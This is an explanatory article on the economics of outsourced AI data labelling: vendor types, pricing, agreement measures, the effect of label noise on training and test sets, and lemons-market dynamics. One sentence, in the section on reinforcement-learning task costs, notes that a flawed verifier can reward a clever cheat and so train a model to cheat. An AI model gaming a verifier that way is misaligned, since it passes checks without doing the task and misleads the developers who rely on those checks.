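# Cost and quality in outsourced data labelling: cheap bids, hidden subcontracting and declining training data

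## What firms buy when they outsource data labelling

Data labelling, also called data annotation, means tagging a photograph, sentence or recording with the answer a machine-learning model should learn to give. AI developers need thousands or millions of these labels to train models and then test them, and they buy many of them from outside firms. The buyer is the firm that orders the data and uses it to train or test a model, the vendor is the company that sells it, and the annotator is the person who labels it, whether or not the vendor employs that person directly. A buyer knows the price of a label before ordering but has to check the work to learn its quality, and a thorough check can cost about as much as doing the work again.

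### What a label is

For a self-driving car, an annotator draws a rectangle round a person in a street photograph and picks "pedestrian" from a menu. With enough of these boxes, a model learns to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, an example from *Humans in the AI loop* by the campaign group Privacy International. For each box, the buyer receives one word and four numbers, which give the box's position and size. Even this takes some judgement, because somebody has to decide what to call a man wheeling his bicycle and whether the box should cover legs hidden behind a parked car.

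Chatbots need a different sort of label. The annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and the developer uses thousands of these choices to train the model towards answers people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There may be no correct choice, since two careful people can disagree about whether a short answer is better than a thorough one.

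Expert work can include writing both a task and the scheme for marking it. A lawyer might write a task about advising a client who wants to leave a supply contract early, then require the answer to find the notice period, mention the exit fee and avoid telling the client to stop paying at once. Developers call such a scheme a rubric. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese trade article on data vendors, reports that some rubrics have forty or fifty conditions and a few have more than a hundred. The buyer can use the rubric to mark any answer the model gives to the task, so one badly written condition distorts the mark of every attempt.

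### Who sells labels

A crowdsourcing platform is a website where many freelancers pick up small tasks, usually for a fixed sum each. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is the best-known example. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) rate crowdsourcing as the cheapest and quickest source of labels in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, which draws on a workshop of more than thirty project managers at the financial-data firm Bloomberg. It is also the hardest source to supervise. Instructions have to be short because workers paid by the task lose money while they read.

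An annotation company recruits, trains and supervises its own teams, often in countries such as India, Kenya or the Philippines. It can sign confidentiality agreements, give annotators detailed feedback and put a manager between them and the buyer. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, ten people who run or manage annotation projects and twelve practitioners who use the data. One practitioner's impression was that the crowdsourcing platform was cheap and good for certain things, while the annotation company was "much higher quality. At a cost though, of course." Some buyers also paid to avoid managing the work themselves, but as a result most had little idea who labelled their data or how those people had learned the job.

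An expert network recruits professionals to write and grade difficult tasks. The most prominent is Mercor, a San Francisco company that places doctors, lawyers and social workers on part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Its chief executive, Foody, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the network has more than five million experts. Far fewer work at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each.

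The boundaries between these suppliers are loose. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose a maker of driver-assistance software wants boxes drawn around the pedestrians in 100,000 street photographs. At an average of five pedestrians per photograph, it needs 500,000 boxes. The firm begins with a specification, which is mainly a guideline on what counts as a pedestrian, how tightly the box should fit and how to treat reflections in shop windows, with pictures of the awkward cases. Tseng and colleagues want one person to be responsible for this document. They also distinguish clarifications, which leave earlier labels valid, from rule changes, which can mean that finished work has to be corrected.

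The firm then sends the specification and some sample images to several vendors and asks for bids. Each bid includes a price, a delivery date and usually a promised accuracy. If one vendor asks 4 cents a box and another 6 cents, the order costs $20,000 or $30,000. The buyer can easily compare those prices, but if both vendors promise 98% accuracy, it has little more than their word to go on. Buyers do care about accuracy. All twelve practitioners whom Wang and colleagues interviewed ranked quality and cost as their top two concerns.

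The next step is a pilot batch, in which several people label the same few items without conferring. The project manager then asks those who disagreed how they read the guideline. Often the guideline is at fault. The pilot also gives both sides a first idea of how quickly and accurately people can do the work, which they can use to set targets.

In production, a team leader hands out each day's images. The annotation companies that Wang and colleagues describe mostly gave recruits two weeks of general training, then a few days on each new project. Some skipped the project training when a deadline was close, and annotators who joined late learned by sitting beside a colleague. One way to set the daily target was to average the output of a strong, a middling and a weak annotator on a sample. Targets then tended to rise, and one annotator's went from 30 images to 40, then 50 and finally 65.

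These companies checked labels in three rounds. A quality analyst, one for every four or five annotators, reviewed all the labels, a senior analyst or team leader re-checked a sample, and the project manager did the final check. Scripts caught missing boxes, but people had to catch more unusual faults, such as a tool that shifted boxes out of place just before it crashed. The labels were around 98% accurate when they left the vendor, judged by the vendor's own reading of the guideline. At that rate, the order above would still contain 10,000 faulty boxes.

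The buyer runs its own checks at delivery and either accepts the work or sends it back. One annotator told Wang and colleagues about a client who rejected a set of roadside images because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel. The original guideline had no such rule. A fence stood in front of the grass in some of the pictures, so no car would have reached it, but the annotator's objection had no effect.

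### How buyers pay

The contract determines who pays for relabelling. When buyers pay per label, they know the bill in advance, and the vendor earns more per hour by working faster. At 4 cents a box, an annotator who takes 45 seconds per box brings in $3.20 an hour, while one who takes 30 seconds brings in $4.80. The vendor earns nothing extra for careful work if nobody checks it. Tseng and colleagues warn that this pricing may encourage faster work, and suggest that a flat rate tied to quality measures may encourage better work. Both claims are practitioners' judgement and were not tested by experiment.

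Hourly pay removes the reason to rush and suits tasks whose length nobody can predict, such as writing a rubric, but it moves the risk of slow work to the buyer. At $4.80 an hour, a box costs 4 cents if the annotator draws 120 an hour and 6 cents if the annotator draws 80. Hourly pay therefore tends to come with timers and quotas, which restore some of the pressure to rush.

A buyer can also pay only for batches that pass inspection. For example, the vendor might deliver 1,000 boxes, and the buyer would check 100 at random and pay if no more than three were wrong. This rewards quality only if the inspection tests what the buyer needs. Because the sample is random, a vendor with a long-run error rate of 2% will fail on about one batch in seven, while a vendor with a 5% rate will pass on about one in four. The vendor earns little from accuracy beyond what the test requires. It also bears the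 risk of unwritten rules like the one about gravel, so a sensible vendor will raise its price to cover that risk.

Vendors may pay annotators on different terms from those they agree with buyers. The Indian annotators were mostly on salaries, but a rising daily target that did not count corrections to rejected work can make a salary feel much like piece pay. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist who labelled data for the vendor Invisible Technologies on commission, earning more for each extra task. For expert data, Huxiu describes vendors basing their quotes on the expert's usual earnings and the time the task takes, plus the cost of writing the grading criteria, setting up software and finding errors. Pay is the largest part. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites a report by The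 Information that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

### How buyers measure quality

The most direct measure of quality is accuracy, the share of gold questions that an annotator gets right. Gold questions are tasks whose correct answers the project manager already has, mixed in with the real tasks so that annotators cannot pick them out. Tseng and colleagues recommend that gold questions make up at least 5% of the work, and more when annotators are inexperienced. Gold questions also give annotators a reason to stay careful. They work well for boxes and tags, but much less well for choosing between two decent chatbot answers.

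Where no answer key exists, a buyer can have two or more annotators label the same item independently and count how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them when one answer is far more common than the other. Imagine two annotators sorting 1,000 photographs by whether they contain a cyclist. Each says yes to 50, but they coincide on only 25 of these. They agree on 950 photographs out of 1,000, or 95%, and yet for every photograph one of them marked "yes" the other was as likely as not to have marked "no". Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, corrects for this:

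alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement here is 5%. Assigning the same number of yeses and noes at random would produce about 9.5% disagreement, so alpha is roughly 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Boxes and outlines need a measure that allows for near misses. The usual one is intersection over union, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and an annotator draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 18,000 pixels and together cover 22,000, for a score of 0.82. The same 10-pixel error on a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 40 tall gives 400 over 1,200, or 0.33. A single pass mark is therefore much stricter on small objects than on large ones, and an average score can hide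 poor work on the pedestrians who are hardest to see.

High agreement does not make a label correct. If three annotators are each right nine times in ten and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. But if the guideline doesn't cover people wheeling bicycles and all three annotators label them as cyclists, they will agree perfectly on those images and every label will be wrong from the buyer's point of view. This is why Tseng and colleagues tell managers to review some of the items on which everyone agreed. They also discourage annotators of equal experience from settling doubts among themselves, since that can spread a shared misreading. Gold questions measure agreement with whoever wrote the answer key, and that person can be wrong too. Low agreement on preference ratings may mean that annotators were careless or simply that people differ on the question.

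### From image tags to graded tasks

For a long time the typical product was a tag. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told Huxiu that work in the Mechanical Turk era meant sorting spam and marking stop signs for self-driving cars, which any diligent group could do. Chatbot developers then began to buy preferences between answers, and later worked solutions and grading criteria from MIT and Harvard PhDs and mathematics olympiad medallists. Mahapatra sells the newest of these products, so his account may be biased. The stages also overlapped, since the annotators Wang and colleagues studied were still drawing boxes for cars in 2020 and 2021, when the industry was already sizeable.

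By late 2026 the sought-after product was a task packaged with an environment and a verifier. The environment is a practice copy of systems such as a company's email, calendar and booking system, where a model can make mistakes without doing harm. The verifier is the program or rubric that grades the attempt. A program can easily grade invoice entry by comparing amounts and dates, but grading a trip arranged from a manager's one vague sentence of instruction is harder and relies on an expert's rubric. Unnamed insiders told Huxiu that a full record of someone doing a piece of office work could sell for around 10,000 yuan. In November Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, though about 91% of its revenue in the first half of the year had come from developers of foundation models, according to figures relayed by 茄子. Pay for this work varies widely.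 In October recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, while *The AI Training Rate Card*, a count of advertisements from 7 November to 4 December by the job board AITraining.jobs, found median rates for law roles ranging from $20 an hour on one platform to $141 on another. These are wages offered to annotators, not prices charged to buyers. Some of the spread comes from hiring in different countries, but even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

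## How much label quality is worth paying for

A buyer that wants a better model can pay more per label in the hope of fewer mistakes, have several annotators label each item, or buy more items. The best option depends on what kind of mistakes the annotators make and how much the buyer spends on each example after labelling.

### Several annotators for one item

Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, and each annotator is right 80% of the time. If three annotators label the same photograph and the buyer takes the majority answer, that answer is right when all three are right or when exactly two are. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. A particular pair is right and the third annotator wrong with probability 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128, and there are three such pairs, which adds 0.384. The vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five annotators,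 the chances of five, four and three correct answers are 0.328, 0.410 and 0.205, and the vote is right 94.2% of the time. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for 2N + 1 annotators who are each right with probability p:

accuracy of the vote = sum, for i from 0 to N, of C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i

Here i is the number of wrong answers, and C is the number of ways to choose which labellers gave them. Returns fall quickly. At 5 cents a label, each pair of extra opinions costs 10 cents. The first pair adds 9.6 percentage points to accuracy, the second adds 4.6, and the third adds 2.5.

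A majority vote can also be less accurate than one good annotator. If three annotators are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right 91% of the time, so the buyer would get better labels for less money by keeping only the best one. But it is hard to know which one is best. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's accuracy without an answer key. It takes a provisional answer for every item, such as the majority vote, and scores the annotators against those answers. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the annotators who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In this example, the 95% annotator would end up outvoting the other two combined.

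All of this assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. In a hypothetical set of photographs, 10% show a pedestrian only as a reflection in a shop window. The guideline doesn't mention reflections, and every annotator makes the same wrong choice about them. Each annotator is right on 88.9% of the other photographs, so average accuracy is still 80%. Three annotators now reach 86.9% and five reach 89.0%, but adding more can't raise accuracy above 90%. Dawid and Skene's method can even make things slightly worse, because it would give less weight to an annotator who guessed correctly what the buyer wanted and so disagreed with everyone else.

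Sheng and colleagues expected real annotators to share mistakes, but their experiments used computer-generated labels with independent errors, so their results are closer to a best case for repeated labelling.

### More labels or better ones

A more accurate dataset is only useful if it produces a better model, and a model can learn a surprising amount from labels that are often wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out why. Take a task with two possible answers, let r be the share of labels that are wrong at random, and let e be the model's true error rate. The model disagrees with a label either because the model is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. So:

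measured disagreement = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + e(1 − 2r)

If two candidate models have true error rates of 5% and 10%, and 20% of the labels are wrong, the models will disagree with 23% and 26% of the labels. The better model's lead shrinks from five percentage points to three. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a lead 0.6 times as large takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8 times, as much data. In general, the data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2r)², where r is the share of labels that are wrong. Labels with 5% errors require about 1.2 times as much data as perfect ones, and labels with 40% errors require 25 times as much. At 50%, the labels are equivalent to coin tosses, so no amount of data will show which model is better.

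A label with error rate r is worth about (1 − 2r)² of a perfect one. The proof, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988, covers a learner that picks the best-fitting rule from a finite list. It gives an amount of data that is guaranteed to be enough, and real training may need less. The formula is only a rough guide for large neural networks, but a buyer can use it to compare two quotes.

Suppose one vendor sells labels at 5 cents with 20% errors, and another sells them at 12 cents with 5% errors. A cheap label is worth 0.36 of a perfect label and a better one is worth 0.81, so a dollar buys 7.2 units of useful data from the first vendor and 6.75 from the second. The cheap labels are the better buy if labels are the only expense. But the buyer also has to collect each photograph, store it and run it through training. If that adds 10 cents per example, a cheap example costs 15 cents and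 a better one 22, and a dollar buys 2.4 units with the cheap labels and 3.7 with the better ones.

| What the buyer orders for each photograph | Label cost | Wrong labels | Useful data per dollar, labels only | Useful data per dollar, with 10 cents of processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap label | 5 cents | 20% | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Majority of three cheap labels | 15 cents | 10.4% | 4.2 | 2.5 |
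| One better label | 12 cents | 5% | 6.75 | 3.7 |

In this case, the cheap labels are the better buy only while processing costs less than 0.6 cents per example. Above that, the buyer should pay at most 11.25 cents plus 1.25 times the processing cost for the more accurate label. That limit is nearly 24 cents when processing costs 10 cents, and about $1.36 when it costs a dollar.

The table also shows that when photographs are free, three votes on one item are a poor use of money compared with single labels on three items. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) similarly finds in theory that cleaning every label by majority vote before training takes slightly more labels in total than training on the raw ones. In the table, voting becomes slightly better once each photograph costs 10 cents to process.

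Sheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained simple models on twelve public datasets. They hid the true answers, generated labels that were right only 60% of the time, and tested the models on clean data. When an item cost three times as much as a label, five votes per item beat single labels on eleven datasets for the same total spending, and tied on the twelfth. When items were free, either strategy could win, depending on how noisy the labels were and how much new examples could still improve the model. Average accuracy was 79.5% when extra labels went to items whose correct label was uncertain based on both the existing votes and a trained model's predictions, against 73.7% when the labels were spread evenly.

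The example assumes that paying 7 cents more will lower the error rate, which is a question for pay experiments. Even if it does, another method may be cheaper. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) had 924 annotators outline surgical instruments in video frames, some on Mechanical Turk and the rest at four annotation companies. They gave separate groups of annotators three versions of the instructions, ranging from seven slides with 168 words to sixteen slides with pictures and 961 words. They also compared the companies' work before and after internal review. With the longer instructions, review left the typical overlap score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Better instructions helped far more. A buyer pays for instructions once but pays for review on every image. The companies' work was also more accurate than Mechanical Turk's,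 and cost between 24.5% and 81.5% as much.

### Errors that lean one way

The noise formula covers random label errors and is badly misleading for systematic ones. Suppose that 1% of the 500,000 pedestrian boxes in the earlier order surround people wheeling bicycles, and that the annotators have marked all of these people as cyclists. The 1% error rate is well within a promise of 98% accuracy. Ordering 4% more data, the amount the formula gives, would not compensate for these errors, because the larger order would contain the same proportion of them. The model would learn from thousands of examples to label people wheeling bicycles as cyclists.

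Uneven errors do this kind of harm only when wrong labels outnumber right ones on some kind of item. Diochnos describes a model of noise in which each item has its own error rate, because people find some items harder than others, but the rate always stays below one half. The right label is therefore the most common one for every kind of item, and enough data will reveal it.

Whether labelling errors concentrate on one kind of item matters more than whether anyone intends harm. Diochnos shows that an adversary who can only decide whether to flip the labels of randomly chosen items forces the learner to collect no more data than random errors would. An adversary who can also choose the items is much more dangerous. Suppose the buyer wants a model with less than 1% error, and two candidate rules differ only on a kind of item that makes up 1% of cases. The adversary replaces just under 1% of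 the dataset with wrongly labelled copies of that item. The learner then sees the item equally often with each label and can't tell which rule is right. Diochnos takes the general limit from Kearns and Li, who showed that no method can guarantee an error rate below ε when the share of such corruption is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Even without an adversary, a gap in the guideline concentrates a careless vendor's mistakes on one kind of item.

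A buyer should therefore spend differently on reducing random and systematic errors. For random errors, it can compare prices as above, and the cheap labels will sometimes be the best choice. To reduce systematic errors, it needs to pay for a better guideline and for people who know the subject, and a buyer can easily order three votes on every item while spending nothing on either.

### Mistakes in the test set

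Errors in a test set usually do more harm than errors in a training set, because the buyer uses the test set to choose between models. Even random errors make the models harder to compare. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, models with true error rates of 1% and 2% will appear to have error rates of 5.9% and 6.8%, so most of the measured error comes from wrong labels.

Systematic errors in test labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 photographs in a test set carry the same wrong label. Model A has learned this mistake, perhaps because the same vendor labelled its training data, and gives that label to all 30. It is right on 96% of the others. Model B is right on all 30 and on 98% of the others. By the test labels, A scores 96.1% and B scores 95.1%, so the buyer picks A, even though its true accuracy is 93.1% and B's is 98.1%.

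Test sets are also cheap to improve. Buying five labels at 12 cents each for 5,000 test photographs costs $3,000, while moving all 500,000 training boxes from the 5-cent vendor to the 12-cent one costs an extra $35,000.

The best-known evidence comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021). In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they examined the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets that researchers had used for years. They used trained models to flag labels that looked unlikely, then had five Mechanical Turk workers review each flagged item, or each item in a sample for the two largest datasets. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors. Most of the errors were systematic, and the average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. ImageNet,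 the standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, had 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or 6%.

These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only what the models had flagged. Experts who checked a sample of the unflagged ImageNet images found problems with 16% of them, although more than half of those were images that fitted more than one label. Even corrections that all five workers agreed on were occasionally wrong.

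Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found that correcting the test labels left their ranking largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model that ranked first by the original labels, fell to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had become better at reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The researchers then simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once about 9% of the remaining labels were wrong, compared with 2.9% on the same measure in the actual dataset. Private datasets are often noisier than famous benchmarks, so a company's test set could plausibly exceed that error rate without the company knowing. The researchers advise spending on test labels first, even if that leaves only enough money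 for lower-quality training labels, but they call the exact split an open question.

### Noise in preference data

Most of the work above concerns tasks with a right answer. Recent experiments on choices between two chatbot answers suggest that random errors do substantial harm, but that a buyer can undo much of it in software. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 20% or 40% of the pairs in existing datasets of human preferences, then trained small models on the result. In some runs they trained a reward model, which scores answers, and used it to pick the best of 20. In others they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the pairs without a reward model. GPT-5 then judged how often the resulting answers beat those of the starting model. The table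 gives the win rates for a dataset of helpful dialogue.

| Model and training method | No added swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, standard reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, standard reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, standard DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, noise-corrected DPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, standard DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
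| Qwen-3-1.7B, noise-corrected DPO | 83.4% | 81.2% | 73.0% |

According to the noise formula, swapping 20% of the pairs removes 64% of the useful data, regardless of existing errors. The Llama reward model lost only 1.7 points, which suggests it had far more data than it needed. The Qwen reward model lost 7.9 points, and with 40% of the pairs swapped, its choices were worse than the starting model's ordinary answer.

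The noise-corrected method gives less weight to pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's predictions, on the assumption that many are mistakes. With 40% of pairs swapped, it brought Llama to 85.6%, about the same as standard DPO with none swapped. A buyer with that data would have gained about as much by changing the training formula as by fixing every swap. However, the method's inventors ran the comparison, and the swaps were random, which is the easiest kind of error to correct. Their theory also covers errors that cluster on difficult prompts, but only if the error rate on each prompt is below one half.

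Real preference errors seem to cluster. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. It estimates that 39% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, are noisy, compared with 3.6% in HelpSteer and 48% in SHP. If all the noise in SHP were random error, it would take about 500 SHP pairs to equal one clean pair. More likely, much of this "noise" is honest disagreement, which a buyer can't remove by paying for more careful annotators.

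Estimates of the damage also vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites an experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which 10% more flipped preferences cut the win rate by 30%, a much steeper fall than any in the table. Because results differ so much between experiments, a buyer would need to run a trial on its own data before deciding how much to pay for preference accuracy.

Choosing the right pairs may matter more than volume or label accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the project over about nine months, at 10 to 70 cents a pair. At those prices, 12 million pairs would cost between $1.2 million and $8.4 million. Curation changed both which pairs were included and how accurate their labels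 were, so the gains can't be credited to either one alone. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) isolates the effect of prompt choice better. Training on only the 10% of prompts where preferences between possible answers varied most gave a win rate of 37.0%, slightly higher than the peak of 36.5% with the full dataset.

### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

The processing cost in the earlier example was 10 cents, but for the graded tasks that AI developers now buy, it can be hundreds of dollars. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training favours whatever the verifier marked as successful. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that cheap tasks therefore cost developers more than they save. They work at Mechanize, which builds and sells reinforcement learning tasks, so they would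 profit if developers agreed.

In their calculation, each task gets 64 attempts in a training run, and each attempt produces 500,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI then charged customers for Grok 4, each run costs $480 per task. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the lifetime cost is $2,400. Spending only $100 on the task itself would then make little sense, because a poor task could waste the much larger sum spent on training. They predicted in August 2025 that within about a year developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task.

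The premise has support from outside the business. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model learns from every token in ordinary pre-training, whereas in reinforcement learning it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives feedback on whether it succeeded. Computing costs per piece of feedback are therefore high.

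The dollar figures are less certain. In the company's experience, attempts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, and the 500,000 figure assumed another year of fivefold growth. The calculation also uses the price customers paid for Grok 4 rather than the cost of the computing. Erdil and colleagues defend this price as the income a developer gives up by using its computing capacity for training instead of selling it, but that holds only if customers would have bought the capacity. If the price were three times the cost of running the model, and the capacity would otherwise have stood idle, the lifetime figure would be $800.

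That difference could change which supplier costs less. Suppose 60% of a cheap supplier's $100 tasks are sound, against 90% of an expensive supplier's $1,000 tasks, and that training on faulty tasks doesn't improve the model. If computing costs $2,400 per task, each sound task costs about $4,170 in total from the cheap supplier and $3,780 from the expensive one. If computing costs $800 per task, the totals are $1,500 and $2,000.

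A developer can also test tasks before using them. Four trial attempts would cost about $30 at the original prices. If they exposed every faulty task, the developer could discard those before spending the other $2,400, and a sound cheap task would cost about $2,620 in all, compared with $3,540 for a sound expensive one. So the argument for expensive tasks is strongest where faults are hard to spot. A broken task that no attempt can pass is fairly easy to find, but a verifier that rewards a clever cheat may seem to work and then train the model to cheat, which would do more harm than wasted computing.

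So the company is probably right that quality is worth more as computing per task rises, which also follows from the noise formula. But that doesn't mean developers should spend about as much on a task as on running it, because the right amount depends on how much quality the extra money buys and how many faults the developer can catch by itself. Huxiu's insiders quoted a price of around 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for a full record of a piece of office work, which is roughly in line with the prediction, but that price is for a different product at the top of the market.

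### Why buyers underpay anyway

Even when better labels are worth their price, the person choosing the vendor may have little reason to buy them. In the earlier example, 500,000 labels from the 12-cent vendor hold as much useful data as 1,125,000 from the 5-cent vendor. The purchasing manager saves $3,750 by buying the cheaper labels for $56,250 instead of the accurate ones for $60,000. Processing the cheaper labels then costs $112,500, compared with $50,000 for the accurate ones. If the team that trains the model pays for processing, the purchasing manager still meets the target even though the company spends $58,750 more overall.

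The harm also tends to arrive late. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in 2020 who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. The interviewees worked in or on projects based in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The researchers looked for data cascades, their term for early data problems that cause compounding trouble later. They found at least one in the accounts of 92% of interviewees, and two or more in those of 45.3%.

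| Source of the cascade | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Conditions in the physical world, such as a camera that moves | 54.7% |
| Too little knowledge of the subject, including when deciding what counts as a correct label | 43.4% |
| Conflicting rewards for developers, experts and data collectors | 32.1% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% |

Cascades of the first kind took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use. By then the project may have a different manager, and the contract with the vendor may be over. Developers often measured the accuracy of the whole system but not the quality of the data, so they noticed a problem only after it had affected the model. One interviewee, who worked on credit assessment in India, said that insurers' past decisions on claims, which served as the correct labels,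 were wrong 10–15% of the time and that nobody could go back and correct them.

Rewards also discouraged work on data quality. Interviewees said that work on models brought publications and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and went unrewarded. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data collection and annotation, especially in India and in East and West Africa, but still expected high performance. The people collecting the data had even less reason to care about its quality. A start-up founder told the researchers about a health worker in India who earned 3,000 rupees a month whether or not she collected good data, and who eventually lost the motivation to do it.

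The interviews are better evidence of how data problems stay hidden than of how common they are. The researchers found interviewees partly through personal contacts and referrals, relied on interviewees' memories, and chose fields where data is scarce and failure is serious. The 92% is also not the share of AI projects with bad labels, because the most common kind of cascade often had nothing to do with annotators. Some models for detecting eye disease, for example, failed because they were trained on spotless images and the real ones had specks of dust.

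Buyers of preference data also have trouble judging how much better labels are worth. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that the link between annotation quality and later model performance is unclear. A manager who asks for another 7 cents a label knows the added cost, but may need two full training runs, one on each vendor's labels, to show how much the more expensive labels improve the model.

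## How cheap bids displace better suppliers

A buyer that can't tell careful labels from careless ones before paying will offer the same price for both, and that price may be too low for careful vendors to do the work. Economists call this loss of good sellers, caused by buyers' inability to judge quality in advance, adverse selection. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained it with used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is a bad one, or "lemon", but a buyer can't tell by looking, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price. Owners of good cars often keep them rather than accept that price, so most of the used cars for sale are lemons.

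### The lemons model applied to labels

Suppose careful labels cost a vendor 10 cents to make and are worth 14 cents to the buyer, while careless ones cost 4 cents and are worth 5. If half the labels on the market are careless, the average label is worth 9.5 cents, and a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than that. Careful vendors would lose at least half a cent on every label, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only careless labels remain, the price falls to about 5 cents, and careless vendors can still make up to a cent a label. Nobody sells careful labels any more, even though buyers and careful vendors would both have gained from a price of 12 cents.

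Careful vendors can stay in the market as long as the average label is worth at least 10 cents, which requires five labels in nine, or about 56%, to come from careful vendors. If 60% do, the average label is worth 10.4 cents. At that price a careful vendor makes a profit of 0.4 cents a label and a careless one makes 6.4, so the market mostly attracts careless newcomers. If the market began with 100 vendors of equal size, 60 of them careful, nine more careless vendors would be enough to drive the careful ones out.

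With many grades of quality, trade can stop completely. Akerlof imagines cars whose value to their owners is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and buyers who value each car at one and a half times as much. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them, and the average car left is still worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

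The labelling example depends on careful labels costing more to make. A vendor can also underbid its rivals by paying lower wages or organising the work better, without being any less careful. In the surgical-video experiment by Rädsch and colleagues, the annotation companies were both cheaper and more accurate than Mechanical Turk.

### Mechanical Turk as a market for lemons

In 2010 Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University and co-author of *Get Another Label?*, argued that Mechanical Turk was a market for lemons. Giberson summarises the reasoning in *An Example of Ways Poorly Constructed Markets Can Fail*. The platform had no reputation system for annotators, so buyers couldn't tell who would work carefully. Pay that reflects average effort is too low to keep the good annotators, and as they leave, quality and pay fall together.

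Ipeirotis, who both used and studied the platform, restated his case in *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (2011). He observed that effective wages of $1 an hour or less were not uncommon, and that new buyers had to test annotators they didn't know, paying good and bad ones the same low rate during the test. He inferred that uncertainty about quality kept everyone's pay close to what careless work was worth. He did not measure how many good annotators there were, whether they were leaving, or what they could earn elsewhere. Low pay could have a simpler cause, since anyone with a computer and some spare time can do easy tasks.

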